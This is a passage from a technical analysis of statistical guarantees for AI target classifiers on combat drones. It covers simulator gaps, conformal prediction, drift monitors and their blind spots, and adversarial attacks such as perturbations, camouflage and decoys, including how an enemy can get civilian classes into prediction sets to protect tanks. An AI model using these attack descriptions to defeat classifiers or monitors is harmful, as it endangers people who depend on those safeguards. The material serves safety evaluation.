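The measured gap covers a single step, but a mission has many. If errors at different steps were independent, 63 percent of 200-step runs would include at least one step outside a limit that holds 99.5 percent of the time. One large error may not cause a crash, but the guarantee for a single step doesn't carry over to the mission. The simulated disturbances also point in random directions, so they largely cancel out. A real robot with a worn motor may drift the same way at every step.

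A developer can avoid the problem of steps by measuring the gap over whole engagements. The earlier munition example assumed that real and simulated miss distances never differ by more than 2 metres. Suppose 60 paired firings show no larger difference. Then, with 95 percent confidence, at most 4.9 percent of future firings will differ by more. The developer must count these as possible failures, so the bound on the failure probability is about 5 percent, no better than the bound from 60 failure-free trials without a simulator.

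Going lower requires an assumption about the engagements between the measured ones, and the natural one is smoothness. If similar conditions produce similar errors, a measurement at one point limits the error nearby. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) use this assumption in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. Their gap is a function that can be larger in some states than in others. It consists of a curve fitted to the measured errors, an allowance for the distance to the nearest measured state and an allowance for random noise. The distance allowance requires a known limit on how fast errors change between states, and the noise allowance requires a limit on the variance of the noise.

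The test used a wheeled robot steering around obstacles in Gazebo, a robot simulator. A controller designed with an earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

Such a method would be very hard to transfer to live trials. Every possible state must be within 0.017 units of a measured one. Even for a robot described by only two coordinates and a heading, that takes at least 4.9 million measured states, each with all 441 possible commands. The proof also bounds the noise separately for each state and command, but the controller relies on all the bounds at once, which would require a further correction. The guarantee covers the robot's average path, so individual runs can still stray.

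Sangeerth and colleagues measured the gap between a mathematical model and the Gazebo simulator, which they assume is close to reality. They leave measurements on real hardware to future work. Smoothness is plausible for a wheeled robot or a falling munition but doubtful for a classifier, because a small change in an image can change the label from "bus" to "tank".

### Why averages gain most and unseen failures least

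Pairing live trials with simulated runs helps when live results vary and the simulator predicts part of that variation. Suppose a drone fails to identify its target in 30 percent of live trials, and the simulator gives the wrong outcome in 5 percent of scenes, with errors equally common in both directions. The live outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the differences between live and simulated outcomes have a variance of 0.05. With enough simulated runs, 60 paired trials could estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 250 unpaired ones.

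If the drone fails in 1 percent of engagements, the live outcomes have a variance of about 0.01. A simulator that predicts half of the real failures and adds an equal number of false ones is right in 99 percent of scenes, but the differences between its predictions and the live outcomes also have a variance of about 0.01, so pairing gains nothing. To help, the simulator would have to predict more accurately which engagements fail, and more than half of 60-trial series would contain no failure to check it against.

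SureSim showed this effect on a real robot. When Badithela and colleagues tested π0 only from three easy starting positions, it scored 98.3 percent. Live and simulated scores had a correlation of about −0.05, and the differences between them had twice the variance of the live scores. No version of SureSim did better than the live trials alone, however many simulations it added. The better a system performs, the less we can learn from its live trials about how well the simulator predicts failure.

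A developer should therefore decide what to estimate with the 60 live trials. The trials can improve estimates of the average share of vehicles found, the average position error or the rate of a common fault, but they can't support a claim of a 0.1 percent failure probability, with or without pairing.

Badithela and colleagues propose concentrating live trials where simulation and reality are likely to differ most, which might help. The developer would then have to weight the results, as with importance sampling in simulation.

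### Trials on a range and engagements at the front

Every guarantee in this section that avoids assumptions about the simulator still assumes that the live trials come from the same distribution as the later engagements. Bashari and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method. If the trials take place on a test range and the engagements at the front, the 4.9 percent figure applies only to further trials on the range.

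Test ranges differ from battlefields in ways that the number of trials doesn't reflect. They usually have open ground, a known set of target vehicles and weather good enough to fly in. If only 6 of the 60 trials take place at dusk, the upper bound on the failure rate at dusk is 39 percent, even with no failures. If all the trials use the same three vehicles, the developer has seen 60 approaches but only three examples of a target, and the binomial formula no longer applies to a front with hundreds of different vehicles.

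The developer can treat the difference between the test range and the front like the difference between simulator and reality, by weighting the trials or adding a shift margin. A margin of 0.05 in total variation distance would raise the bound from 4.9 to 9.9 percent. Live trials replace an assumption about the renderer, the sensor and the physics with a narrower one about the place, the targets and the conditions. This helps because sensor noise and motor wear are present on the range and don't have to be modeled. But 60 more trials on the same range would not measure how much its conditions differ from those at the front.

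## Recalibrating and detecting shift after deployment

Once a system is in use, reports from the front can supply combat data that range trials could not. If those reports show whether each prediction set contained the truth, the developer can adjust the threshold as they come in. Without such reports, software can still check whether new images differ from earlier ones and raise an alarm if they do.

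### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target error rate α with a working rate α_t that changes from case to case. The threshold for case t is the 1−α_t quantile of the calibration scores, so a lower working rate gives larger sets. After each outcome, the working rate becomes

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

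where err_t is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a covered case raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss.

If the working rate is negative, the set contains every class and can't miss, so the rate must rise. If it is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate must fall. Each step is smaller than γ, so the rate always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up T updates gives

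α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − number of misses).

The left side can't be larger in size than max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ. Dividing by Tγ gives the guarantee:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

This proof does not use probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one an opponent chooses, and requires neither overlap nor a shift margin.

For α = α_1 = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the bound is 9.1 percentage points at γ = 0.01 and 1.9 points at γ = 0.05. It is this large mainly because it also covers having too few misses, which happens when the sets are larger than necessary. By the same equation, misses can exceed the target number by at most α_1/γ + 1, which is 11 in 1,000 cases (1.1 points) at γ = 0.01.

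Gibbs and Candès tested the method with γ = 0.005 on daily forecasts of share price volatility. With a fixed error rate, coverage for some companies strayed far from 90 percent, for example during the 2008 financial crisis. When the method updated the error rate, coverage over 500-day windows varied around 90 percent about as much as it would by chance. These updates relied on learning the correct answer every day, which may not be possible in combat.

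### What a long-run average permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it ensures coverage only on average over the stream of cases. If real images are so unlike the simulated ones that the true class always scores above every calibration example, every prediction set misses the true class until the working rate turns negative, which takes 12 misses at γ = 0.01 and 3 at γ = 0.05.

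A long easy period allows a longer run of misses afterward. After about 900 covered cases in a row at γ = 0.01, the working rate is close to 1 and the threshold is very low. If conditions then change suddenly, the system can miss 112 times in a row, and the average error over both runs is still only 11 percent.

The working rate can also settle into a cycle. If only a full set can cover the truth, the system returns every class about nine times, until the rate climbs back to zero. The next set is empty or wrong, the rate drops by 0.009, and the cycle starts again. The average error is exactly on target, but none of the sets helps an operator. This doesn't always happen. Argüello Ron and colleagues report that on the search-and-rescue robot, adaptive inference gave informative sets where plain and weighted conformal prediction returned every class.

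A larger step size γ shortens the runs of misses but makes the prediction sets swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès show that the best γ depends on how fast the ideal working rate changes, which nobody knows in advance.

Strict targets are harder still. If the target is one miss per 1,000 cases (α = 0.001) and γ = 0.01, a single miss can make the system return every class for the next 900 cases. Reducing γ to 0.0001 avoids this but allows 11 misses in a row at the start.

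### Outcomes that arrive late

It may take days to establish what a strike hit, and the system may have handled many more vehicles by then. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a fixed delay of τ cases. If τ is 20, the outcome of case 1 sets the working rate for case 21, the outcome of case 2 sets it for case 22, and so on. The stream therefore splits into 20 separate sequences, each of which follows the ordinary rule and has the ordinary guarantee.

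Adding the 20 guarantees multiplies the bound by 20. For γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the bound rises from 1.9 to 38 points, and the part that limits excess misses rises from 0.3 to 6 points. If only full sets can cover the truth, each of the 20 sequences needs three misses of its own before it produces one, so the system misses 60 times in a row instead of 3.

The developer could instead keep one working rate and update it whenever an outcome arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that similar guarantees hold when outcomes arrive up to D rounds late, though some constants become D times as large. But *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that the rate can overshoot, because the system makes several predictions before an update takes effect. In the same example, the system would stop missing after 22 cases,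 with 19 of those misses still unreported. As those reports arrived, they would push the working rate down to −0.89, and the system would return every class for nearly 200 cases.

The effect of a delay also depends on how fast conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt simulated prediction errors with delays of up to 40 steps. When errors persisted from one step to the next, the ratio of the delay to the time they persisted predicted performance much better than the delay alone. The ratio was less informative for other kinds of change. If an enemy changes its camouflage every week and damage reports take two weeks, each update corrects for camouflage that is no longer in use.

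Staff can also follow up on only a limited number of strikes at once. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems with this kind of limit on how many pending outcomes they can track.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Missing outcomes do more harm when they differ from the observed ones. Suppose a drone sees 1,000 vehicles and engages 200 of them, mostly those in clear view, and only these 200 are later identified. The prediction sets miss 2 percent of the engaged vehicles and 12 percent of the rest, so the overall miss rate is 10 percent, as intended. Because the updates use only the engaged vehicles, they shrink the sets until the miss rate in that group reaches 10 percent. The miss rate for the other 800 may then rise well above 12 percent, and the rise would go undetected because those vehicles are never identified.

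The usual correction resembles importance sampling. It divides each update by p_t, the chance of seeing that outcome, so an outcome with a 1 in 10 chance of being seen counts ten times. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) developed this method for a robot arm whose human teacher corrects it only some of the time. The paper updates the threshold itself instead of the working rate, but the principle is the same.

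This requires knowing p_t for every case. p_t may depend on the image, but a developer who calculates it from the image alone gets biased updates if misses are less likely to be reported than hits. p_t must also be above zero. If a firing rule forbids attacks on any vehicle whose set includes "bus", and outcomes come only from attacks, then p_t is zero for all those vehicles and no weight can make up for the missing data. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) prove a bound for a related method, and the bound gets worse as the smallest p_t falls. Their guarantee is also an average over which outcomes come in, so a single campaign can do worse. Zhao and colleagues caution that their own guarantee is asymptotic, whereas robots usually work for a limited time.

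Sometimes the system learns the true class only if its prediction set contains it, as when an operator picks the correct class from a short list. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) handles this case for independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) extends it to an opponent who reacts to earlier sets. That extension assumes the system always learns whether the set contained the true class, which fails if an operator simply ignores a wrong list.

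A developer can avoid relying on engagements for labels by checking vehicles at random. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), the system either returns a set or requests the true label, and it gets no feedback on whether a returned set was right. Out of T cases, it requests labels for a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3), which is 100 out of 1,000 or 10,000 out of a million. Because the choice is random, the labels represent all the vehicles, not just the engaged ones.

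The guarantee is weak for short campaigns. Under Skalse and colleagues' bound, expected coverage with 11 candidate thresholds could fall short of the chosen level by up to 41 percentage points over 1,000 cases and up to 4 points over a million. The proof also assumes that the opponent fixes the sequence of cases in advance and doesn't react to the system. Someone also has to identify the chosen vehicles, including those that are hard to reach.

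### Reports that are wrong

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, study the effect of false reports. If the target miss rate is 10 percent and 5 percent of reports are wrong at random, the true miss rate settles at about 5.6 percent, because most false reports record covered cases as misses. In their tests on photographs from 100 classes, random errors raised coverage above the target and made the sets larger.

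Combat reports are more likely to be wrong in one direction than the other. If units report half of all misses as correct identifications, the updates stop at a reported miss rate of 10 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the difference between the number of false misses and the number of false hits.

One of their remedies ignores impossible reports, such as a miss by a set that contained every class. Another estimates how often reports are wrong by returning sets whose outcome is certain. During this phase, the system returns every class in nine-tenths of the cases and no classes in the rest, which keeps the average on target. For random errors, the method assumes that hits and misses are equally likely to be misreported, so it wouldn't correct for units that hide their mistakes.

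### Betting against exchangeability

A developer who can't repair the threshold may still be able to detect that the guarantee no longer applies. One way is to use a conformal test martingale, which relies on the kind of imaginary gambler that Chen and Weng used to certify a robot's performance, except that here the gambler bets that the cases are not exchangeable. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using this method to decide when a model needs retraining.

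For each new case, the software computes a p-value, which is the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are also independent of one another, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the gambler's money after each case by

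1 + b(p − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses b as −1, 0 or 1, or spreads the money among them, before seeing p. With b = −1, an unusually high score multiplies the money by almost 1.5 and an unusually low one by almost 0.5. Under exchangeability the game is fair, so by Ville's inequality a gambler who starts with one unit has a chance of at most 1/c of ever reaching c units. An alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off falsely, however long the system runs.

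If, from the first case on, every new score is higher than all earlier ones, the money reaches 100 units after 12 cases. A late shift takes longer to detect because a gambler who always chooses b = −1 typically loses over 4 percent per case while nothing changes. After 1,000 ordinary cases, the gambler would need about 123 extreme scores to recover the losses and reach 100 units. Practical strategies therefore switch between betting and waiting. Detection also slows as cases from after the shift join the pool of earlier scores, because later scores then look less unusual.

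Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) address both problems in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* by comparing each new score with a fixed reference set and dividing the starting money among gamblers who begin betting at different times. The gambler who begins just after the shift has only a small share of the money but hasn't lost any of it. The detection delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no method with the same protection against false alarms can do better for every starting time.

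In tests on artificial data and on photographs with added corruption, an earlier method's median detection delay was about nine times as long when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary cases. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary cases, the new method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods.

The false-alarm guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable while conditions stay the same. Scores from successive video frames aren't exchangeable, so a developer would do better to use one score per engagement. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that the assumption also fails when the monitored model keeps adapting, because its scores can change even if conditions do not.

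### Monitoring without labels

Computing a conformal score requires the true class, but a monitor can use any number computed from the image alone, such as the classifier's confidence. Liu and colleagues' method works this way. The reference set should be real images, for example from a test range. If it were renderings, differences in colour or sensor noise could trigger the alarm on the first flight, even if the prediction sets still had the right coverage.

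Another approach tests a window of recent images. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023) choose several confidence levels and use the binomial formula to find the smallest share of ordinary images that should exceed each one. The system raises an alarm if the shares in the recent window fall far enough below these minimums. In tests on ImageNet with added noise and other changes, this detected shifts at least as well as standard two-sample comparisons, with far less computation. But false alarms add up over repeated tests, as wrong acceptances do. At a rate of 5 percent per window, 100 separate windows without any shift would produce at least one false alarm 99 percent of the time.

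The monitor may never detect a small shift. Liu and colleagues reduce the gambler's winnings to allow for chance errors in the reference set. With 1,000 reference images, 95 percent confidence and their simplest allowance, the gambler can expect to profit only if the average rank of new scores moves by more than 4.3 percentage points. Suppose 3 percent of images now show tanks with welded cages, and all score higher than every reference image. The average rank moves by only 1.5 points, so the chance of an alarm stays below the false-alarm limit however long the monitor runs. But if the prediction sets miss every caged tank, these misses alone bring the miss rate to 3 percent, three times a target of 1 percent. Detecting this shift would require more than 8,000 reference images.

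Moderate shifts can take hundreds of cases to detect. If the average rank moves from 50 to 60 percent, an alarm set at 100 units would, by a rough calculation, take at least 200 cases to sound, even with the best possible stake. If the shift came after 4,000 ordinary cases, the delay would be about 600 cases.

Inputs alone can't reveal a pure concept shift, so Prinster and colleagues combine two martingales to tell the kinds of shift apart. One uses labelled scores, weighted to allow for mild covariate shift, and the other uses only the inputs. If only the first raises an alarm, they diagnose a change in the relation between input and label. If both do, the inputs may have moved too far for weighting to correct. The first martingale depends on field reports, which have delays and gaps.

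### Acting on an alarm

An alarm at 100 units means that either the cases are no longer exchangeable or an event with at most a 1 percent chance has occurred. That is enough reason to withdraw the stated coverage and hand identification to a human operator. It doesn't mean that a shift is 99 percent likely, and coverage may not have fallen, since the new images may be easier than the old ones. Setting a new threshold requires labelled cases from the new conditions.

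Commanders also have to plan for false alarms. If 1,000 drones each carry a monitor with at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, up to ten drones can be expected to raise one even if nothing changes. Raising the alarm level from 100 to 1,000 units cuts that to at most one, but in the simple betting game the monitor then needs about six more cases to detect even the most extreme shift.

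The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. The 1/c bound limits false alarms but not missed shifts, so even a monitor that never bets satisfies it. To show that the guarantee still holds, the developer needs recent outcomes with known labels. For a 1 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, that again means 299 randomly chosen cases without a miss, provided that conditions have not changed since collection began.

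## What combat adds: adversaries, unseen targets and linked failures

Even a perfectly realistic simulator would leave some problems unsolved. The enemy chooses many of the conditions, some vehicles are of types new to the classifier, failures in one campaign can share a cause, and the system can perform well on average but badly on one group. Each problem invalidates a different step of the guarantee and needs its own fix.

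### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The binomial bound applies to engagements drawn at random from the simulator's mix of conditions. Suppose that mix has equal shares of 20 conditions, such as kinds of smoke, jamming and terrain. The system fails in 2 percent of engagements under one condition and never under the others, so its overall failure probability is 0.1 percent. An enemy who finds that condition and creates it in every engagement raises the failure probability to 2 percent. More runs from the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1 percent.

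The developer can instead bound the failure probability under each condition separately and report the highest bound. If 3,000 runs under each of the 20 conditions produce no failures, every bound is 0.10 percent. The failure probability under any mix of the 20 conditions is a weighted average of their failure probabilities, so it cannot exceed that of the worst condition. The highest bound can be too low only if the bound for the worst condition is too low, so, unlike the lowest bound among 20 software versions, it needs no correction for repeated testing. This method takes 60,000 runs and covers only the conditions on the list.

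Updating the threshold after each outcome works even against conditions that an enemy chooses, but it controls only the long-run average.

### Attacks of limited size

An enemy can also tamper with the images through adversarial perturbations, which are often too small for people to see. Researchers usually cap the total size r of the changes, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, attacked a classifier of small photographs in this way, and the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to nearly zero at very small r. The attack raises the score of the true class, so that score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores.

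One repair is to calibrate on worst-case scores. For each calibration image, the developer computes the highest nonconformity score the true class could get under any allowed change, and sets the threshold from these scores. Before the attack, the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, so its worst-case score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α. An allowed attack can't raise the true class's score above that worst case, so the prediction set still contains the true class with probability at least 1−α.

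Computing the exact worst case for a large network is impractical, but randomised smoothing gives a limit without any knowledge of the network's inner workings. The developer adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. Two nearby images have similar distributions once the noise is added, so any yes-or-no result has a similar probability for both. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, apply this to the event that the set contains the truth. They add noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then follow the ordinary procedure. Coverage under attack is at least

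Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the worst case, coverage depends only on how far the noise moves the image in the direction of the attack, and an attack of size r shifts that distance by r/σ standard deviations. With α = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the formula gives Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or 78 percent. To guarantee 90 percent, the developer calibrates for Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or 96.3 percent.

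The table's second and third columns follow from the formula. The set sizes are averages that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured on unattacked images with σ = 0.5, for a guarantee of 90 percent under attack. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Attack size r | Guaranteed coverage if calibrated for 90% | Calibration level needed for 90% | Set size, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Set size, ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
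|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 87.7% | 91.9% | 2.7 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 78.3% | 96.3% | 3.7 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 61.1% | 98.9% | 5.3 | 98 |
| 0.75 | 41.4% | 99.7% | 10 | 275 |
| 1.00 | 23.6% | 99.95% | not reported | 1,000 |

The jump to all ten classes at r = 0.75 comes from a shortage of calibration data. The required level leaves a miss rate of 0.27 percent, which needs at least 369 calibration images, but the experiment used about 205. Strict targets need even more. For α = 0.001 and r = 0.25, the minimum rises from 999 images to about 6,050.

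Earlier methods averaged the score over many noisy copies of each image. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that the first of these methods ignored the error in estimating that average. Correcting for it made the prediction sets include every class. They reduced the average set size by reshaping the scores and, in one case, retraining the classifier. The sets then averaged 2.3 of 10 classes and 18 of 100 at r = 0.125, and 59 of 1,000 at r = 0.25. They used 256 noisy copies per image, which would be a burden for a drone's computer. In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, a large model took 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet photographs with one noisy copy each, and 71 minutes with 128.

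The single-copy guarantee requires noise that the attacker can't predict. An attacker who recovered a fixed noise sequence from a captured drone could design attacks that exploit it.

The guarantee also assumes that the image, before any attack, is exchangeable with the calibration data. If those data are renderings, the guarantee for the robust sets covers only slightly altered renderings. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that robustness to input changes has no established link to robustness under distribution shift.

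The same starting point limits a test proposed in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), which uses less computation to check whether an attack could have changed the classifier's top answer. On ImageNet at r = 0.14, 70 percent of images passed the usual test, which used 1,950 noisy copies of each, and 56 percent passed the new test, which used one. The new test wrongly passes at most 5 percent of all images on average, but that limit is not guaranteed for any particular input, class or group.

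Another approach is to attack the calibration images too. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, change each colour value by up to 8 or 16 of its 255 levels before computing the scores. If the enemy uses the same attack at the same strength, the attacked calibration and deployment images are exchangeable again. The prediction sets are larger than necessary if the enemy's attack is weaker, and they contain the true label too rarely if it is stronger. In tests on four image collections with a target of 90 percent, coverage stayed between 88 and 92 percent only for attack strengths near the one used in calibration. Training the classifier on attacked images too made the sets much smaller.

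These attacks are larger than those in the table, since changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a size r of 1.74. But Qian and Xing used the same simple, single-step attack for calibration and testing, so their results don't show how well coverage would hold against an enemy who used a better attack of the same size.

An enemy may also attack without trying to lower coverage. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) mentions attackers who want to enlarge the sets or who target only some classes. If a drone may fire only when the prediction set contains no civilian class, an enemy can protect a tank by getting "bus" into the tank's prediction set. The set still contains "tank", so coverage is unaffected.

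### Why camouflage and decoys exceed the limit

An enemy with paint, nets and plywood does not have to keep r small. Suppose a painted panel fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels in a standard 224-by-224 image and changes each of the square's 300 colour values by half its range. The panel covers only 0.2 percent of the image, but the size of the change is √(300 × 0.25), or about 8.7. In the ImageNet test, the prediction sets already contained all 1,000 classes at r = 1.

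*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports camouflage patterns that look ordinary to people but substantially lower the confidence of several object detectors. The paper leaves tests on physical objects to future work.

A limit on area suits physical objects better than a limit on r. *CertVLA* (2026) uses one to protect robots whose AI model turns images and instructions into actions. The software covers parts of the image with a fixed set of masks, so that at least one mask hides any patch up to a given size, whatever the patch looks like. It accepts an action only if it stays consistent when a second mask covers another part of the image. This can work against a sticker on a wall, but a camouflage net covers the whole vehicle, so a mask large enough to hide the net also hides the vehicle.

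An inflatable decoy is meant to look like a tank, so "tank" may be the most reasonable inference from the image even though the correct label is "decoy". The developer can treat known decoys and camouflage patterns as further conditions and bound the failure probability for each. If the classifier has no class for decoys, its prediction set cannot include the correct label at any threshold.

### Targets of an unknown type

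When a vehicle's type is missing from the classifier's list, even a prediction set containing every listed class omits the true type. Neither weights nor a wider margin can therefore bring the miss rate below the share of such vehicles at the front.

The system can at least try to recognise that a vehicle is new. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a test that needs no examples of new types. The developer chooses a score for how unusual an image is, such as its distance from known vehicles in the network's features, and computes it for n calibration images of known types. The new vehicle's p-value is

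p = (1 + number of calibration images at least as unusual) / (n + 1).

If six of 1,000 calibration images are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 7/1,001, or about 0.7 percent. If the system flags every vehicle with a p-value of at most 1 percent, it flags at most 1 percent of known vehicles on average. This follows from the rank argument if known vehicles are exchangeable with the calibration images.

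This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many new types go unflagged. A random score would satisfy it while flagging only 1 percent of new types. Suppose a good score flags 60 percent of them, and a drone sees 950 known vehicles and 50 new ones. The score flags about 10 known vehicles and 30 new ones, which an operator can examine. The other 20 new vehicles get prediction sets that look ordinary but can't contain the correct label. A new model of ambulance that resembles a known troop carrier is likely to be among them.

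Operators with little time may want to limit the share of flags that are false alarms, which is about a quarter in this example. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can do this. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the vehicles with the k smallest p-values. With α = 0.1, the expected share of false alarms is at most 10 percent. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that this limits only the average, so the share on a particular mission can be higher. For a weapon, the number of new vehicles left unflagged is more important, and the procedure doesn't limit it.

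*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) instead assumes that cases with new labels are exchangeable with the rest. Under that assumption, a log of field sightings can be used to estimate how common new types are. Suppose the log holds 1,001 vehicles. The latest is equally likely to be any of them, and its type is new only if that type appears only once in the log. The chance of a new type is therefore the expected number of types that appear exactly once, divided by 1,001. If that number is about 12, the chance is about 1.2 percent. A simulator can't supply this figure, because its library contains only types that someone has modelled. The estimate fails when an enemy brings in a new vehicle in large numbers, because the sightings before and after its arrival are not exchangeable.

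### Failures with a common cause

Suppose a system fails in 0.1 percent of engagements, and all of its failures come from a condition present in 1 percent of campaigns, such as a particular kind of jamming. In those campaigns it fails in 10 percent of engagements (0.1 percent divided by 0.01), so a campaign of 1,000 engagements produces about 100 failures if the condition is present and none if it is absent.

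The average is still one failure per campaign. If failures were independent, fewer than one campaign in 1,000 would have more than five, but here, on average, one campaign in 100 has 100 failures. A correct bound on the failure probability of a randomly chosen engagement therefore does not limit the number of failures in one campaign.

Shared conditions also weaken the evidence from simulation. Suppose the developer draws 30 campaign settings at random and simulates 100 engagements in each. The chance that none of the settings includes the bad condition is 0.99 to the power 30, or 74 percent, and in that case all 3,000 runs finish without a failure. Simulating 10,000 engagements in each setting leaves that chance at 74 percent. A developer who saw no failures in those 300,000 runs and wrongly applied the binomial formula to them would get a bound of 0.001 percent, a hundredth of the true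 failure probability.

A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the average equally well. If each setting has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same setting, N runs are equivalent to N / (1 + (m−1)ρ) independent runs. In the example, ρ is about 0.1, and the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 278 independent ones and the 300,000 runs to about 302. With 30 settings, this number can't exceed about 303, however many runs the developer adds.

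The developer can get a valid bound by counting each setting as one case. If 30 settings produce no failures, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most 9.5 percent of settings would produce a failure in the same number of runs. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes 299 failure-free settings. Thirty runs per setting can be enough, because a setting with a 10 percent failure rate has a 96 percent chance of failing at least once in 30 runs. With about 9,000 clean runs spread over 299 settings, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that at most about 1.04 percent of settings have a failure rate of 10 percent or more. The hard part is drawing 299 settings that are independent and representative of future campaigns.

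Prompt reports from the front can limit the damage. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the third failure comes after 30 engagements on average. A commander who suspends the system at that point avoids most of the 100 failures, but if reports arrive 200 engagements late, about 20 more will happen before the commander can act.

A shared calibration set links errors even when the vehicles have nothing else in common. If its scores happen to be too low, every drone using the resulting threshold misses too often. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two p-values from the same n calibration cases is 1/(n+2), or about 0.001 for 1,000 cases. They also show that these small correlations add up in Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to check whether a batch contains any novelty. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test designed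 for a false alarm rate of 5 percent has a rate of 20.5 percent. To correct this, they construct adjusted p-values that, with a chosen confidence, are valid for the particular calibration set in use. Given that set, the p-values of independent vehicles are independent, so standard tests for combining them work again.

### Averages that hide groups

A guarantee for every individual image would be the strongest remedy for a misleading average, but *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* cites a 2019 result by Barber and colleagues that such a guarantee is impossible without strong assumptions.

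The reason is a lack of data near any single image. Suppose a method guarantees 90 percent coverage for every image, whatever the distribution. Take a photograph of a bus and a region of very similar images around it, so small that 1,000 calibration images would almost never include one from it. The calibration data then can't show which label is correct in that region, yet the guarantee must hold whether the label is "bus", "tank" or "howitzer". The method receives practically the same data in each case, so it returns the same sets. Those sets must therefore contain each class about 90 percent of the time, which means that with ten classes, the average set contains at least about nine. For an unbounded numerical quantity, such as a position error, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

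The argument requires continuous inputs, where such a small region exists around almost every image. It does not apply to a short list of groups that each make up a real share of the cases. The developer can calibrate each group separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction, or label-conditional conformal prediction when the groups are the classes. To decide whether "ambulance" belongs in a prediction set, the system compares the score for "ambulance" with a threshold computed only from ambulances, so it does not need to know beforehand that the vehicle is an ambulance.

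Setting a separate threshold for each class suits a rule that forbids firing whenever the prediction set includes a civilian class. If the threshold for "ambulance" is set for a miss rate of 0.1 percent, at most 0.1 percent of ambulances will have sets that omit the correct label, however rare ambulances are in the traffic. A higher threshold puts "ambulance" into more sets, including those of military vehicles such as troop carriers, so the system holds its fire more often.

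The larger problem is the amount of data required. For 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1 percent, each group needs its own 2,995 calibration cases, so twelve civilian vehicle types need 35,940. Extending the guarantee to every combination of vehicle type, four lighting conditions and three ranges creates 144 groups, which need 431,280 cases.

A weaker guarantee needs far fewer cases. The developer computes one threshold for each of the 12 types, each of the four kinds of light and each of the three ranges, and uses the highest of the three that apply to a candidate label. Raising a threshold can't reduce coverage, so the guarantee holds for each of the 19 groups. This takes at most 56,905 cases, and fewer in practice because every case counts towards three groups. But the guarantee for ambulances then holds only on average over light and range, so the system might still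 miss most ambulances at dusk and long range.

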